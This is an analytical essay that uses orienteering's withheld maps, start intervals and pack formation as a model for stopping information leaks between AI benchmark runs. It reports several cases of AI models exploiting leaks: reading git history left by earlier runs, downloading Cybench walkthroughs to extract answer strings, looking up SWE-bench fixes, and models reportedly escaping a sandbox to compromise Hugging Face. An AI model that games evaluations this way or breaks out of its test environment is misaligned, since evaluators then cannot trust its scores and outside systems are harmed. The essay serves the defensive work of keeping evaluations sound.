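# Staggered starts and withheld maps in orienteering as a model for preventing leaks between AI evaluation runs

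## What an orienteering race and an AI benchmark each try to keep independent

In orienteering, competitors use only a map and a compass to find their way between marked points in unfamiliar terrain, and the fastest to visit them all wins. An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that developers and outside evaluators use to measure what an AI model can do. Both produce rankings, which lose their meaning if some of those ranked had help from others who had already tackled the same problem. To prevent this, race organisers send competitors off one at a time, hand over the map only at the start, and keep news of the course from those still waiting. Evaluators have to guard against leaks, in which information about a benchmark question, its answer or an earlier attempt reaches an attempt that should have worked without it. A search found no published evaluation protocol modelled on orienteering,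 so the comparison is a tool for analysis, not a description of current practice.

### A race from start to finish

Under the International Orienteering Federation's *Competition Rules for IOF Foot Orienteering Events* (2024), individual races normally use an interval start, in which competitors leave one at a time at equal intervals and are each timed from their own start. The interval is one minute in sprint races, two in middle-distance races and two or three in long-distance races. Since the winner of a long-distance race needs about 90 minutes, about thirty competitors can be on the course at once.

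A competitor at a championship first waits in a warm-up area, which the organiser may turn into a quarantine, a closed zone without outside communication. A clock at the pre-start shows when to come forward. After passing the pre-start, she can pick up her control descriptions, a strip of symbols describing the exact location of each point she must visit. A second clock, at the start line, shows the competition time. At her start time, she takes her map and sees the course, the ordered set of points printed on it, for the first time.

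The points are called controls. Each has an orange and white flag, a code number and an electronic unit. She records her visit by registering her electronic card at the unit, which is called "punching". If she misses a control or visits them out of order, she gets no placing. The timing system stops her clock at the finish line, and she hands in the card or downloads its data.

Between the start and the finish, a competitor is supposed to navigate alone with her map. The federation forbids competitors to seek, accept or give help except after an accident. British Orienteering's *Rules of Foot Orienteering* (2026) also ban intentionally running with or behind others to profit from their skill, though competitors still run together in packs.

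### A benchmark run from start to finish

An item is one question or task in a benchmark, and a run is one attempt at it by one model. Many evaluators call these "tasks" and "trials", as the AI company Anthropic does in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. In the simplest case, a run consists of a question, a reply and a mark. Most problems with leaks arise with agents, which *Messier* (2026) defines as a model paired with a scaffold, the software that turns the model's outputs into actions and returns the results.

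*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) splits an evaluation run into loading, starting and scoring. Software loads the task and its computing requirements, then puts a virtual machine into a fixed starting state. The agent receives the task description and some metadata and begins its loop of actions. A scoring program then scores the result between 0 and 1.

The model's starting conditions are as tightly defined as the orienteer's. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming inside a game engine, each run opens with a single message, and every later message to the model is tool output. Every run has the same time budget, number of tool calls, system prompt and tools, and the model never sees the reference solution.

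The agent works in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems as far as its settings allow. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can configure software for deployment, builds new containers for each run on an internal network and tears them down afterwards. The agent's internet traffic passes through a logged proxy that lets it reach software registries. To score a run, the test software collects only the files that the item names in advance, then destroys the agent's environment. It lays the files over a clean copy in a new sandbox and runs hidden checks there.

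The evaluator usually runs each item more than once, because a model's output varies between attempts and a single run is weak evidence of how often the model succeeds. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends several runs per item to reduce uncertainty. The network is a group of ten governments and the bodies that test AI for them.

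### Two reasons for independence

A race time or benchmark score should measure the ability of the runner or model that produced it. If an orienteer follows a better navigator through the hard part of a course, her time reflects her own running and the other person's map reading. If a model finds notes from an earlier run, its score reflects its ability to find notes. The time and the score are recorded correctly in these cases, but they don't measure the ability being tested.

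The other reason to keep runs independent is that evaluators repeat them. Orienteering offers less guidance here, because nobody runs the same course twice in a competition. Ten runs count as ten pieces of evidence only if none of them informs another. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that three all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. Suppose instead that a successful run leaves its solution where later runs find it, and that any run which finds a solution succeeds. Then all three succeed whenever the first does, which happens 75% of the time, and the average success rate over the three runs rises from 75% to 89%. The chance of at least one success stays at 98%, because a run must succeed unaided before there is a solution to pass on. The leak would therefore be invisible to an evaluator who reports only the chance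 of at least one success, but it would raise the reported chance that all three succeed from 42% to 75%.

In some internal tests, Anthropic observed its model Claude gaining an unfair advantage by examining the git history, a stored record of code changes, that previous runs had left behind. The company also warns that runs can be dependent even when no information leaks between them. If several runs fail because the same machine ran short of memory, their failures are only one piece of evidence.

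If the results of *n* evaluation runs have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average is only as precise as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent runs. With a correlation of 0.5, ten runs are therefore about as informative as 1.8 independent runs.

### What leaks, and what a leak needs

Three kinds of information can leak: the item, the answer and the solution trace, which is any record of how a run tackled the item, such as notes, code, search queries or a transcript. In orienteering, the item is the course, the answer is the exact location of a flag, and the trace is the route someone took to it. Seeing an item early allows preparation but leaves the work to do, while having the answer makes the work unnecessary. A trace helps more than the item but less than the answer, and it is probably the hardest of the three to control because every run produces one.

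A leak requires someone or something that holds the information, a channel that carries it, and a receiver that can still use it. A case reported in 2025 by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, met all three conditions. It involved Cybench, a benchmark built from old hacking competitions in which the solver must extract a secret string from a piece of software. Past competitors had posted walkthroughs online, the test environment allowed internet access, and the benchmark kept the original secret strings, so the answers in old walkthroughs still worked. OpenAI's GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for text in the format of the secret string, and submitted what it found.

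A leak fails if any one of the conditions is missing. CAISI also found Claude Opus 4 reading later versions of the code it had to repair in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The channel was open, but none of those versions contained the reference fix for the bug. Race organisers work on all the conditions at once. Keeping the course secret limits who has the information before the race, and quarantine cuts the channel to competitors who have not started. Forking gives competitors the controls in different combinations, which makes a neighbour's route less useful to copy.

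Some leaks happen before a run begins, as when a developer trains a model on data that includes benchmark items. This is training contamination, and its orienteering equivalent is a competitor who has seen the course before the race. To reduce the risk, NIST (2026), the US standards institute that includes CAISI, has opened a programme that tests models on unseen data in NIST's own closed environment.

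Other leaks pass between runs, like the git history that Claude read. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for running many agent benchmarks in one format, addresses these by giving every task its own copy of the environment. The agent's changes stay in that copy, so the original is unchanged for the next run.

The rest come from the outside world during the run, usually through web search. CAISI stresses that this search-time contamination can occur even when a benchmark is newer than the model and so could not have contaminated its training. A run can also affect outside systems. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, OpenAI models reportedly escaped their test environment in 2026 and compromised the Hugging Face platform.

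The timing of a leak matters because a defence against one kind may not stop another. Even a perfectly sealed sandbox can't stop a model from using answers it learned in training, and a new, secret test item is still compromised if the previous run's solution is left on the disk.

### How the parts correspond

| In the race | In the evaluation | Shared purpose | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | Item | Sets the problem | Close, though a course serves for one race and an item may stay in use for years |
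| Map issue | Item delivery | Fixes the moment when work on the problem can begin | Close |
| Start interval | Launch gap between runs | Keeps one attempt away from the next | Loose: the interval separates people who share a forest, while runs may share no space at all, or share storage that outlasts any gap |
| Quarantine | Sandbox | Blocks outside information | Loose: quarantine holds people before they start, while a sandbox encloses a run as it works |
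| Forking | Item variants | Makes a neighbour's solution less useful | Loose: forked competitors still cover the same overall course, while variants may change the question and its difficulty |

The places where the analogy fits loosely follow a pattern. Race organisers have to manage people who move through one shared place and remember what they saw there, and they cannot erase those memories. Without retraining between runs, a model itself carries nothing from one run to the next. Information can pass between runs only through files, caches, networks or other parts of the surroundings, which an evaluator can, in principle, wipe or disconnect.

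### How far a leak moves a score

Let *a* be a model's true accuracy, the share of items it would solve unaided, and let *c* be the share of items that have leaked. Suppose the model always gets a leaked item right, and that the leaked items are no harder or easier than the rest. The untouched items then contribute (1 − *c*)*a* to the score and the leaked ones contribute *c*. The sum is the observed score:

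*a* + *c*(1 − *a*)

If true accuracy is 0.60 and 3% of items leak, the observed score is 0.60 + 0.03 × 0.40 = 0.612. A cheat that works on every item, such as finding the full answer key, sets *c* to 1 and gives a score of 1.00 whatever the model's ability.

The gain depends on the assumed difficulty of the leaked items. If the model would otherwise have failed all of the leaked 3%, its score rises by the full 3 points to 0.63. If it would have solved them all anyway, the score does not change, but the runs on those items are no longer evidence that it can solve them without the leak.

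An error of 1.2 points can change a ranking, because models' scores often differ by less. With the 3% leak, a model with a true accuracy of 0.60 would score above a rival with a true accuracy of 0.61. Some other errors are larger. Anthropic found that the computing resources given to an agent could by themselves shift scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, by 6 percentage points. A leak would have to reach 15% of the items to raise the first model's score by that much.

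Most of the cases that CAISI confirmed are at the low end. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 solved 2 of 498 items by looking up newer code, which added at most 0.4 percentage points to its score. On Cybench, the centre counted three such solutions by GPT-5 across 40 items. If those were three different items with one run each, *c* would be 0.075 and a model with a true accuracy of 0.60 would gain 3 percentage points. The real effect may well have been smaller, because CAISI made varying numbers of runs per model. It could also have been larger, because the centre's transcript-search software may have missed some cases. Small leaks are hard to notice because a score such as 0.612 looks ordinary, whereas a perfect score on a hard benchmark would raise suspicion.

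## Keeping the map, or the test item, secret until the start

Evaluators have to prevent training contamination before a run starts, just as race organisers have to keep competitors from learning the course early. The International Orienteering Federation (IOF) has organisers protect a course in stages, which can start years before the race and end when the competitor picks up her map. The IOF council wrote this secrecy into rule 1.1, the definition of the sport, in *Amendments to foot orienteering competition rules* (2010).

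### From the embargo to the start line

The rule numbers in this section come from the 2024 edition. A newer edition took effect on 1 January 2026 and applied to that year's sprint world championships in Genoa. *Sprint World Orienteering Championships 2026 Bulletin 3* (2026), which the Italian federation, FISO, issued to teams, cites rule 14.4 with the same number and content as in the 2024 edition.

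Organisers start by protecting the terrain. They must choose ground that nobody has used for orienteering for as long as possible (14.2) and embargo it as soon as they decide on it (14.3). From then on, competitors need the organiser's permission to enter (14.4). For the 2027 European championships in Thun, Switzerland, IOF (2025) published an embargo that took effect 28 months before the first race.

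The Genoa embargo covered parts of a working city, and the organisers could hardly keep residents off their own streets. They applied it instead to potential team members and anyone else who might give a competitor an unfair advantage. Athletes could take a train through the closed areas or walk along marked routes. They could also enter buildings from these routes, as long as they did not exit into a closed area. The event office was itself inside the embargoed zone. With so many people free to walk around the terrain, the embargo depended heavily on the athletes' honesty.

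Officials who know the course in advance must keep it strictly secret, and must not reveal the location of the terrain until the organiser publishes it (26.4). Competitors must not survey the terrain, train in it, or try to learn more about the courses than the organiser has told everyone (26.5). After consulting the IOF's event adviser, the organiser must bar anyone whose knowledge of the terrain or the map would give them a substantial advantage, even if they gained it innocently, such as by growing up there (26.6).

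On race day, competitors get their control descriptions only at the pre-start or in the start lanes (18.4). A list of boulders and stream junctions, combined with an old map, could give away much of the course. The organiser lays out the start so that waiting competitors cannot see the map, the courses, the route choices of earlier starters or the direction of the first control (22.6). If necessary, a marked path leads from the start line to a hidden point where navigation begins. Each competitor takes her map at or after her start time (22.7). Her name, number or course appears on or near the map, so she can find the right one without seeing its contents.

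### What the organisers share on purpose

If an older orienteering map of the area exists, the organiser must give all competitors access to a high-resolution copy of the latest edition (15.5). Some local runners will probably own that map already, and the organiser cannot take it back, so sharing it with everyone removes their advantage. In Genoa, the organisers listed all the earlier maps of the embargoed areas and put them online for download.

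At championships, the organiser must also hold a model event on the day before the first race (11.2). Competitors see the type of terrain, the quality of the map and how the controls are set up, and can practise with the electronic punching system. At world championships, all federations must have equal opportunities to train, on terrain as similar as possible to that of the competition (11.6). The Genoa programme included training in the region, two days of test races in May and a week of simulated championship races in June.

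Competitors can therefore prepare thoroughly, and on roughly equal terms, for everything except the course. A team can study an old map for months and plan routes between likely controls, but it does not know which ones the organiser has chosen.

### Secret items, public samples and canary strings

The benchmark equivalent of unused terrain is a newly written item. If its author has never published it or shown it to a developer, it cannot be in a model's training data, though a similar problem might be. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reported on First Proof, a set of previously unseen math problems on which the best AI model scored 6 out of 10.

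A private test set stays secret after its first use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, keeps most of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the version released in June 2026 has 338 problems, of which 12 are public. The public problems work like a model event in orienteering, because anyone can read the logs of runs on them and see which tools the AI model had, what its limits were and how it had to submit an answer.

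The evaluator can also hold back each private item until its run begins. Epoch's prompt contains the instructions, the question and the type of answer required. The model then submits a short program that returns its answer. The prompt omits the correct answer, which the model never needs.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In June 2026, Epoch revised FrontierMath to address errors in 42% of its problems, correcting 135 problems and removing another 12. Most mathematicians could not have reported these errors because they had never seen the problems. Orienteering has the same difficulty, so the IOF has the event adviser check the control sites and the map before the race (31.8).

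The makers of a public benchmark can't keep it secret, but they can ask developers to leave it out of their training data. Developers collect much of this data by automatically copying web pages, so a test set can get in through its download page, copies elsewhere, or papers and forum posts that quote its questions. To help developers filter it out, some benchmark makers put a canary string in every file. This is a long random sequence of characters that should appear nowhere else, so a developer can search for it and discard any document that contains it.

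Canary strings resemble the published map of an embargoed area, because both mark what honest people should avoid. The strings don't stop a developer who ignores them, and they fail when someone copies a question without the string. Even a developer who intends to comply can make mistakes. BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark, carried a canary string, yet OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of it had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, and left BIG-bench out of its published results.

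The string can also be used to test for exposure. If a model can complete it from the first few characters, the training data almost certainly included a document that contained it, though that document may not have held any answers. A model that cannot complete the string may still have trained on copies of the test that lacked it, so a negative result is only weak evidence that the model was not exposed.

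Even when a test item is kept secret, part of its solution may already be public. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a problem that no model had solved before GPT-5.4 Pro. The model appeared to have found a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. This broke no rule, since Epoch allows models to look up mathematical literature, but the problem was easier than its author had intended.

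### Who still sees a private item

The people who write and check an item know both the question and the answer. A funder and the evaluator's staff and contractors may also have access. In a race, the corresponding group is small and must stay independent of the teams. The IOF's event adviser sees the courses in advance but must not be responsible for any participating team (31.5).

An evaluator usually cannot hide the questions from the company whose model is being tested, because most leading models run only on their provider's servers. The provider may promise not to store the questions or train on them, but the evaluator has no easy way to check. The evaluator can keep the correct answers private, but the provider also receives the model's full responses, so it holds a correct solution to every problem the model solves, even if nobody has labelled it as correct.

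Running the model on the evaluator's machines closes this channel. That is straightforward with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The provider of a closed model has to agree to install it in an environment the provider does not control, such as the one NIST has set up for its testing programme. Without such an arrangement, the evaluator can be sure that an item is unknown to the provider only until the item is first run.

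### The FrontierMath dispute

OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark on which its own models compete. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as the funder. Its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and Epoch received that permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which set a record on the benchmark. Epoch then disclosed the funding but did not explain how much of the benchmark OpenAI could see.

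Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to the questions and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch planned to withhold. Epoch was still finalising this set when it published the statement, so it could not yet have used it to check the o3 result. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems but needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else, so a rival developer could not prepare with the same material.

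Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about this. They had signed agreements to keep their work confidential, and most believed that only Epoch would use it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu admitted that the organisation should have pushed harder for the right to be open with them. In the comments on the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that the material would not be used in training, and one commenter urged it to get this in writing.

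None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But outsiders had to take the company's word that it had not, and a private test set is supposed to make that unnecessary. Access can also help a developer that never trains on the problems. For example, it could test several versions of a model on them and release the one that did best.

Epoch promised that in future it would tell contributors and the public about funding and data access from the outset. It also withheld more of the later material from OpenAI. By the time Epoch tested GPT-5.4, OpenAI had all 290 of the problems then in Tiers 1–3, the main part of the benchmark, but lacked the solutions to 53. In Tier 4, a harder set that OpenAI commissioned later, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20 entirely. Withholding whole problems protects a benchmark better than withholding only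 the solutions, because a developer with the questions can still hire mathematicians to solve them.

The withheld problems let Epoch check for an unfair advantage. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the shared problems and 55% of the withheld ones. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two attempts, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of them were in the withheld set.

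These results are strong evidence against wholesale memorisation, which would have pushed the scores on shared problems close to 100%. They are much weaker evidence against a small leak. With 237 shared solutions and 53 withheld ones, the scores on Tiers 1–3 would have to differ by about 15 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If leaked solutions had caused the whole 10-point gap, the share of leaked problems would be 0.10 / (1 − 0.42), or about 17%. The data are consistent with both a leak of that size and no leak at all.

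### Using a course once and a test item for months

At championships, organisers must give a competition map to every accredited person, including team officials and journalists (24.10). The course is then no longer secret, but it only has to stay secret until the final competitor has started, because nobody will compete on it again.

Evaluators reuse items because they want to compare models released months apart. In a race, everyone runs the same course on the same day, so the results are comparable even if next week's course is harder. Evaluators must test a new model on either the items they used for earlier models or fresh ones of unknown relative difficulty. They could run the older models again on the fresh items, but this costs money, and providers eventually withdraw old models.

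Each reuse of a test item is another opportunity for a leak, so even a small risk per evaluation adds up over a benchmark's life. If, for illustration, every evaluation had an independent 1% chance of exposing an item to some future model's training data, the chance that the item had leaked after 50 evaluations would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

One-use items avoid this accumulation. In the Open Problems part of FrontierMath, Epoch uses questions that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, so there is initially no solution to leak. A computer program checks the model's answers. Once anyone solves a problem, the solution is published and Epoch removes the problem from the benchmark. The drawbacks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page, are that problems take a lot of work to create, each solution shrinks the set, and the results do not produce a score for comparing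 models. Epoch charges for access to the checking programs to help pay for new problems. It has committed to offering this access on uniform terms and to nobody exclusively, unlike the original FrontierMath problems.

First Proof's fresh problems yield a score, but with only ten problems the score is imprecise. If the ten were a random sample of similar problems, a result of 6 out of 10 would be compatible with a true success rate from about 31% to 83%. Narrowing that range to 10 percentage points either way would take around 90 problems, and the organisers would have to replace them all for the next round.

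Evaluators can also keep a public set and remove items as they become compromised. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* introduces a benchmark of 68 problems with no known solution as of August 2026. During a run, the models have no internet access and work with an offline collection of mathematics papers, much as orienteers all receive the same old maps. Solutions will probably enter the training data of later models. Epoch can then exclude problems solved before a model's training cutoff (the date its training data ends) and compare all models on the rest. This differs from orienteering, where organisers bar the competitor who knows too much.

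This takes far less work than writing new items, but the benchmark becomes less useful as its problems are used up. With 68 problems, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. With only 17 left, the standard error doubles to about 12. The remaining problems are also likely to be harder than the original set, because people and models tend to solve the easiest ones first, so a score on them cannot be compared with an earlier score on all 68.

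Replacing items is becoming more expensive as models improve. Benchmarks have usually relied on text-only questions that are easy to mark and take a human expert a few hours. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declares this recipe obsolete and recommends longer tasks, images, outputs that are harder to grade and problems beyond human ability. It notes that such benchmarks generally take more time and money to create. An evaluator who could once have written a hundred new questions for each model may now be able to afford only ten.

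A reasonable compromise is to track progress with a large, reused private set and also test each major model on a few fresh items. The evaluator should run an older model on both sets to check whether the fresh items are harder. If the new model's gain over the older one is much larger on the reused items than on the fresh ones, a leak is a plausible explanation. A few dozen fresh items would reveal only a large leak, as the FrontierMath figures show.

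### When the task files contain the solution

Keeping a test item secret until the start is useless if the evaluator includes the solution with the problem, like an organiser who prints the best route on the competition map. This can easily happen with software tasks, because an item may consist of thousands of files that nobody has read in full.

SWE-bench, a well-known case, builds each test item from a bug that programmers had already fixed in a public software project. The agent receives the project's code as it stood before the fix, and hidden tests check whether the agent's own fix works. The code comes with its Git history, a record of saved changes called "commits". In some SWE-bench environments, this history also held commits from after the bug report, including the real fix, so an agent could list them with an ordinary Git command and read the solution.

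Users reported this on the project's public issue tracker in September 2025 and gave examples of agents searching the later history. The known effect on scores is small, since CAISI confirmed only two cases of o3 looking up newer code by any route. But a more thorough agent, or one rewarded in training for checking a project's history, could find many more fixes in the same files.

The maintainers changed the environments to remove the later commits. Git can keep a commit after someone deletes the branch that contained it, and tags, links to remote copies and Git's activity log may still point to it. The evaluator has to remove all of these references and then purge the commits themselves. The earlier commits should stay, even though deleting the entire history would be simpler, because programmers often use them to find out why code looks as it does, and an agent should be able to do the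 same.

An evaluator can check for such leaks before the evaluation starts. They can search the complete package, including the stored history, for distinctive lines from the reference solution. They can also give an agent the package and ask it to find the solution by any means, without solving the problem. Neither test covers material outside the package. If the sandbox allows internet access, the agent may still be able to download a newer release of the same software with the bug fixed.

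## What the start interval achieves in orienteering, and how packs defeat it

A secret course is much less of a test once a competitor can see someone else running it. The other runner reveals her route and, near a control, the position of the flag, in effect leaving a solution trace for anyone within sight. The start interval prevents this leak for as long as it keeps competitors out of each other's view.

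At a forest pace of 5 minutes per kilometre, a two-minute start interval puts 400 metres between runners, much further than anyone can see among dense trees. On open ground it may not be enough. In a 2014 race in Italy that crossed pastures, competitors could see the runner who had started two minutes earlier, according to Martin Lerjen's analysis on the orienteering news site WorldofO. Even in thick forest, the runner behind can catch up.

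### Intervals and start order

The International Orienteering Federation's 2024 rules set general start intervals of one to three minutes (12.17), with the shortest for sprints, which last about a quarter of an hour. Under rule 12.18, the interval at world championships is three minutes in the long distance and in middle-distance qualification, two in the middle-distance final, and one or one and a half in the sprint. At junior world championships, it is two minutes for both forest distances, or one and a half if a class has more than 180 competitors.

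The start order also affects which runners meet. In most finals that follow a qualification race, competitors start in reverse order of their results, with the best last (12.11). For a single race, the organiser sorts competitors into groups, mostly of 15, by world ranking and past championship results. The organiser then draws the order at random within each group and normally starts the top group last (12.5). Strong runners therefore tend to start just before and after other strong runners.

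Competitors from the same federation may not start consecutively at these championships (12.7). If the draw puts two of them together, the organiser places the next competitor in the draw between them. This is probably because compatriots have more to gain than strangers from helping each other, and know each other's pace and habits. A rival between them doubles the gap, to six minutes in a long-distance race with a three-minute interval. Teammates can still meet. IOF's *Long distance for discussion* (2016) has a photograph of Thierry Gueorgiou with his French teammate Lucas Basset at that year's world championships. Gueorgiou had caught Basset, and they ran the last loop of the course together.

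### How much faster the runner behind must be

Suppose a runner takes *T* minutes to complete the course, and the next runner to start takes a fraction *f* less time. The second runner gains *fT* minutes by the finish, so she catches the first if *f* is greater than the start interval divided by *T*.

| Race | Start interval | Race time | Advantage needed to catch the runner ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
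| Sprint | 1 min | 15 min | 6.7% |
| Middle-distance final | 2 min | 33 min | 6.1% |
| Middle-distance final, shortened interval | 1.5 min | 33 min | 4.5% |
| Long distance | 3 min | 90 min | 3.3% |
| Long distance, shortened interval | 2 min | 90 min | 2.2% |

The middle- and long-distance times are the planned winning times in *Bulletin 4*, the organisers' instructions for the 2025 World Orienteering Championships in Kuopio, Finland. By this measure, the one-minute interval separates sprinters twice as well as the three-minute interval separates long-distance runners, who have six times as long to close the gap.

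Differences in speed of 2% or 3% are common even among the best runners. In *Separating runners in Orienteering*, a review of methods for keeping competitors apart, Myrvold, Kocbach and Spjelkavik calculated how fast runners at the 2006 world championships would have been without mistakes. The top 25 differed by 10% from fastest to slowest. If they had started in exact order of ability, each would have been about 0.4% faster than the runner ahead. Over 90 minutes, that is just over 20 seconds, so nobody would have caught the runner ahead through speed alone. A random draw within a group of 15 can give consecutive starts to runners whose speeds differ by several percent.

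Mistakes can close the gap between equally fast runners. If the runner ahead loses *m* more minutes to mistakes than the runner behind, the condition for a catch becomes *fT* + *m* > interval. According to Myrvold and colleagues, the top ten runners in 2006 made a mistake of 20 seconds or more on about every seventh leg, the stretch between one control and the next. The men's long-distance course in 2025 had 28 legs. At that rate, a top runner would make four such mistakes and lose at least 80 seconds, two-thirds of a two-minute interval. The two runners often make their mistakes on different legs, so the gap shrinks and grows during the race.

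### Ackland's model of a pack

When one runner catches another, each affects the other's speed. A writer for Science News recalled a race in which three pairs of competitors came within sight of one another and mostly stayed in sight. He found it hard not to be influenced by whoever was in the lead.

Graeme Ackland and David Butler modelled this process mathematically in *Pack formation in cycling and orienteering* (2001). Each simulated competitor has her own speed, *u*, which depends on her ability. A computer moves all the competitors along a line from start to finish in short time steps. At each step, a competitor runs at *u*(1 + *b*) if anyone is within a fixed distance ahead of her, where the boost *b* is the same for everyone. Otherwise she runs at *u*, even with a rival right behind her.

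The boost covers every way a runner ahead may help the one behind. The runner behind may spot the flag sooner, find a better way through the vegetation, spend less time reading the map or try harder.

Two runners who meet will separate only if the faster one's own speed exceeds the slower one's boosted speed, so with a boost of 8%, the faster runner must be more than 8% faster. Otherwise they form a pack and keep changing places, because whoever is behind speeds up. If they are equally good, each is behind half the time, and the pair moves 4% faster than either would alone. If one is 4% faster than the other, the slower runner is behind about three-quarters of the time. She goes about 6% faster than she would alone, while the better runner gains only 2%.

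A lasting pack therefore forms only when the chasing runner is good enough to catch the one ahead but not good enough to get away from her. If neither makes mistakes, this means an advantage of between 3.3% and 8% in a 90-minute race with a three-minute interval. A two-minute interval widens the range to between 2.2% and 8%. In a 15-minute sprint with a one-minute interval, the range is only 6.7% to 8%. Lerjen suggested in his WorldofO analysis that organisers who have to use a short interval could alternate the strongest and weakest starters. In the model, a strong runner would then pass a much weaker one and leave her behind.

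Ackland and Butler simulated many races and found that packs dominate a race and keep growing if more than 13% of competitors can catch another runner but not get away from them. They could not test this in detail on real races because they had too few start times. The comparisons they could make suggested that the model was accurate when nobody made large mistakes. The model does not let competitors pass each other unseen on different routes, which would keep some packs from forming.

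### The 2005 world championships

In *The effect of pack formation at the 2005 world orienteering championships*, Ackland applied the model to that year's long-distance races in Japan. The start interval was two minutes, and packs in the men's race had led to a formal protest. Ackland focused on the women's race to avoid interfering with the protest. He estimated each woman's own speed from the first third of the course, leaving out mistakes of more than 45 seconds. He set the boost at 8%, in line with earlier work on British races, and ran the simulation to the finish.

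In the real race, Jukkola caught Novikova, who had started two minutes ahead of her. Niggli, who had started two minutes behind Jukkola, then caught them both. Niggli and Jukkola ran on together at a pace Novikova could not match. They caught two more pairs, and at one point six of the eight fastest women appeared to be together. In the simulation, these packs formed and broke up in much the same way, though some runners met slightly later. The simulation also correctly had Haapakoski stay with the leaders while Allston, her partner until then, dropped behind.

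The model predicted the leading group's finishing times to within three minutes, and its largest error for anyone was six minutes. Ackland's simpler predictions, which extended each woman's early pace to the finish, had errors about 250% greater. In the simulation, six women each spent more than 40 minutes with a boost, which is worth about three minutes to a competitor who takes 80 minutes.

This is good evidence that packs influenced the results, but weaker evidence for the exact size of the boost. Ackland tried lower boosts and found they fitted the same race less well, so the data supporting the 8% figure were not entirely independent of the test. Some runners may also have run with others during the first third of the course, so their estimated speeds would already include a boost.

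Ackland also found that in the women's race, only runners who were alone made mistakes of more than two minutes, even though most competitors spent most of the time in packs. The men's race had only one mistake of that size. Running in a pack therefore seems to reduce the risk of serious navigational errors. But part of the pattern could arise because a runner who goes wrong by herself loses her pack and then counts as alone.

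Runners in a pack can also make the same mistake. In WorldofO's *Extreme amounts of grouping at NOC middle* (2009), a competitor at the Nordic championships describes joining a large group around Niggli that all went in the wrong direction on a long leg, so their slow times on that leg were not independent evidence of poor navigation.

The men's simulation suggested that one runner's bad luck could change the results of many others. Schneider won the simulated race, running with Stevenson. In the real race, Stevenson got injured. When Ackland removed him from the simulation at the point of his injury, Schneider formed a slower pair with another runner, and Khramov won, as he did in the real race. Ackland gave this as an illustration, because the model is too uncertain to determine what would have happened to any particular competitor.

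He then repeated the simulation with a four-minute interval. Only a few pairs formed, all late in the race. The model does not include mistakes in the later part of the course, so the real benefit might be smaller. Runners who spend longer alone are likely to make more large mistakes, which would let others catch them.

### How much company helps, and how common it is

Myrvold and colleagues measured the boost at the same championships more directly. They compared each runner's speed on legs run alone and in company, adjusting for how fast the best three runners completed each leg. To isolate running speed, they used only the better half of the legs in each category, which removed most large mistakes. The average gain from company was 2.6% in the men's long distance and 0.85% in the women's. When they included all the legs, the men's gain rose to 6.3%, so more than half of it came from making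 fewer or smaller mistakes.

The gains varied widely among runners. The men's gain in running speed had a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points, and many runners were slower in company than alone. Gains also differed between races, and in the 2007 middle-distance finals they averaged 7.4% for men and 13.1% for women, with mistakes included.

The figures that include mistakes probably overstate the effect of company. A runner often has company because he made a mistake and the next starter caught him. His slow leg counts as time spent alone, which makes the later legs, run in company, look faster by comparison.

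The review notes that its 6.3% agrees very well with Ackland's boost, which it gives as 6%, but Ackland's paper uses 8%. His boost applies only to a runner who has somebody ahead, while the review's figure is an average over everyone running in a pack, including those in front. In his model, the average gain is 4% in a pair of equal runners and 6.4% in a pack of five, because four of the five have the boost at any time. The review's 6.3% is therefore compatible with an 8% boost in a race with large packs, such as the one in 2005, but not in a race where most packs are pairs.

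Most races produce pairs. In the events the review examined, about 40% of runners were running with others by the end, usually with one other person. Groups often formed within the first three or four controls and usually by the seventh or eighth. They rarely grew, because the next runner ahead of a new pair is normally two intervals away. With a two-minute interval, that gap is four minutes, and a pair running 6% faster than that runner, at about 5 minutes per kilometre, needs about 13 kilometres to close it. Many groups also broke up. In the women's middle-distance final of 2007, only six of the 32 groups that formed still existed at the finish.

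The review describes the long trains of runners in 2005 as an anomaly and attributes them to poor course planning. The first part of that course was technically difficult, so runners made many early mistakes and many were caught. Ackland tested his model on a race where packs were unusually important, so his results are a poor guide to how much packs matter in an ordinary championship.

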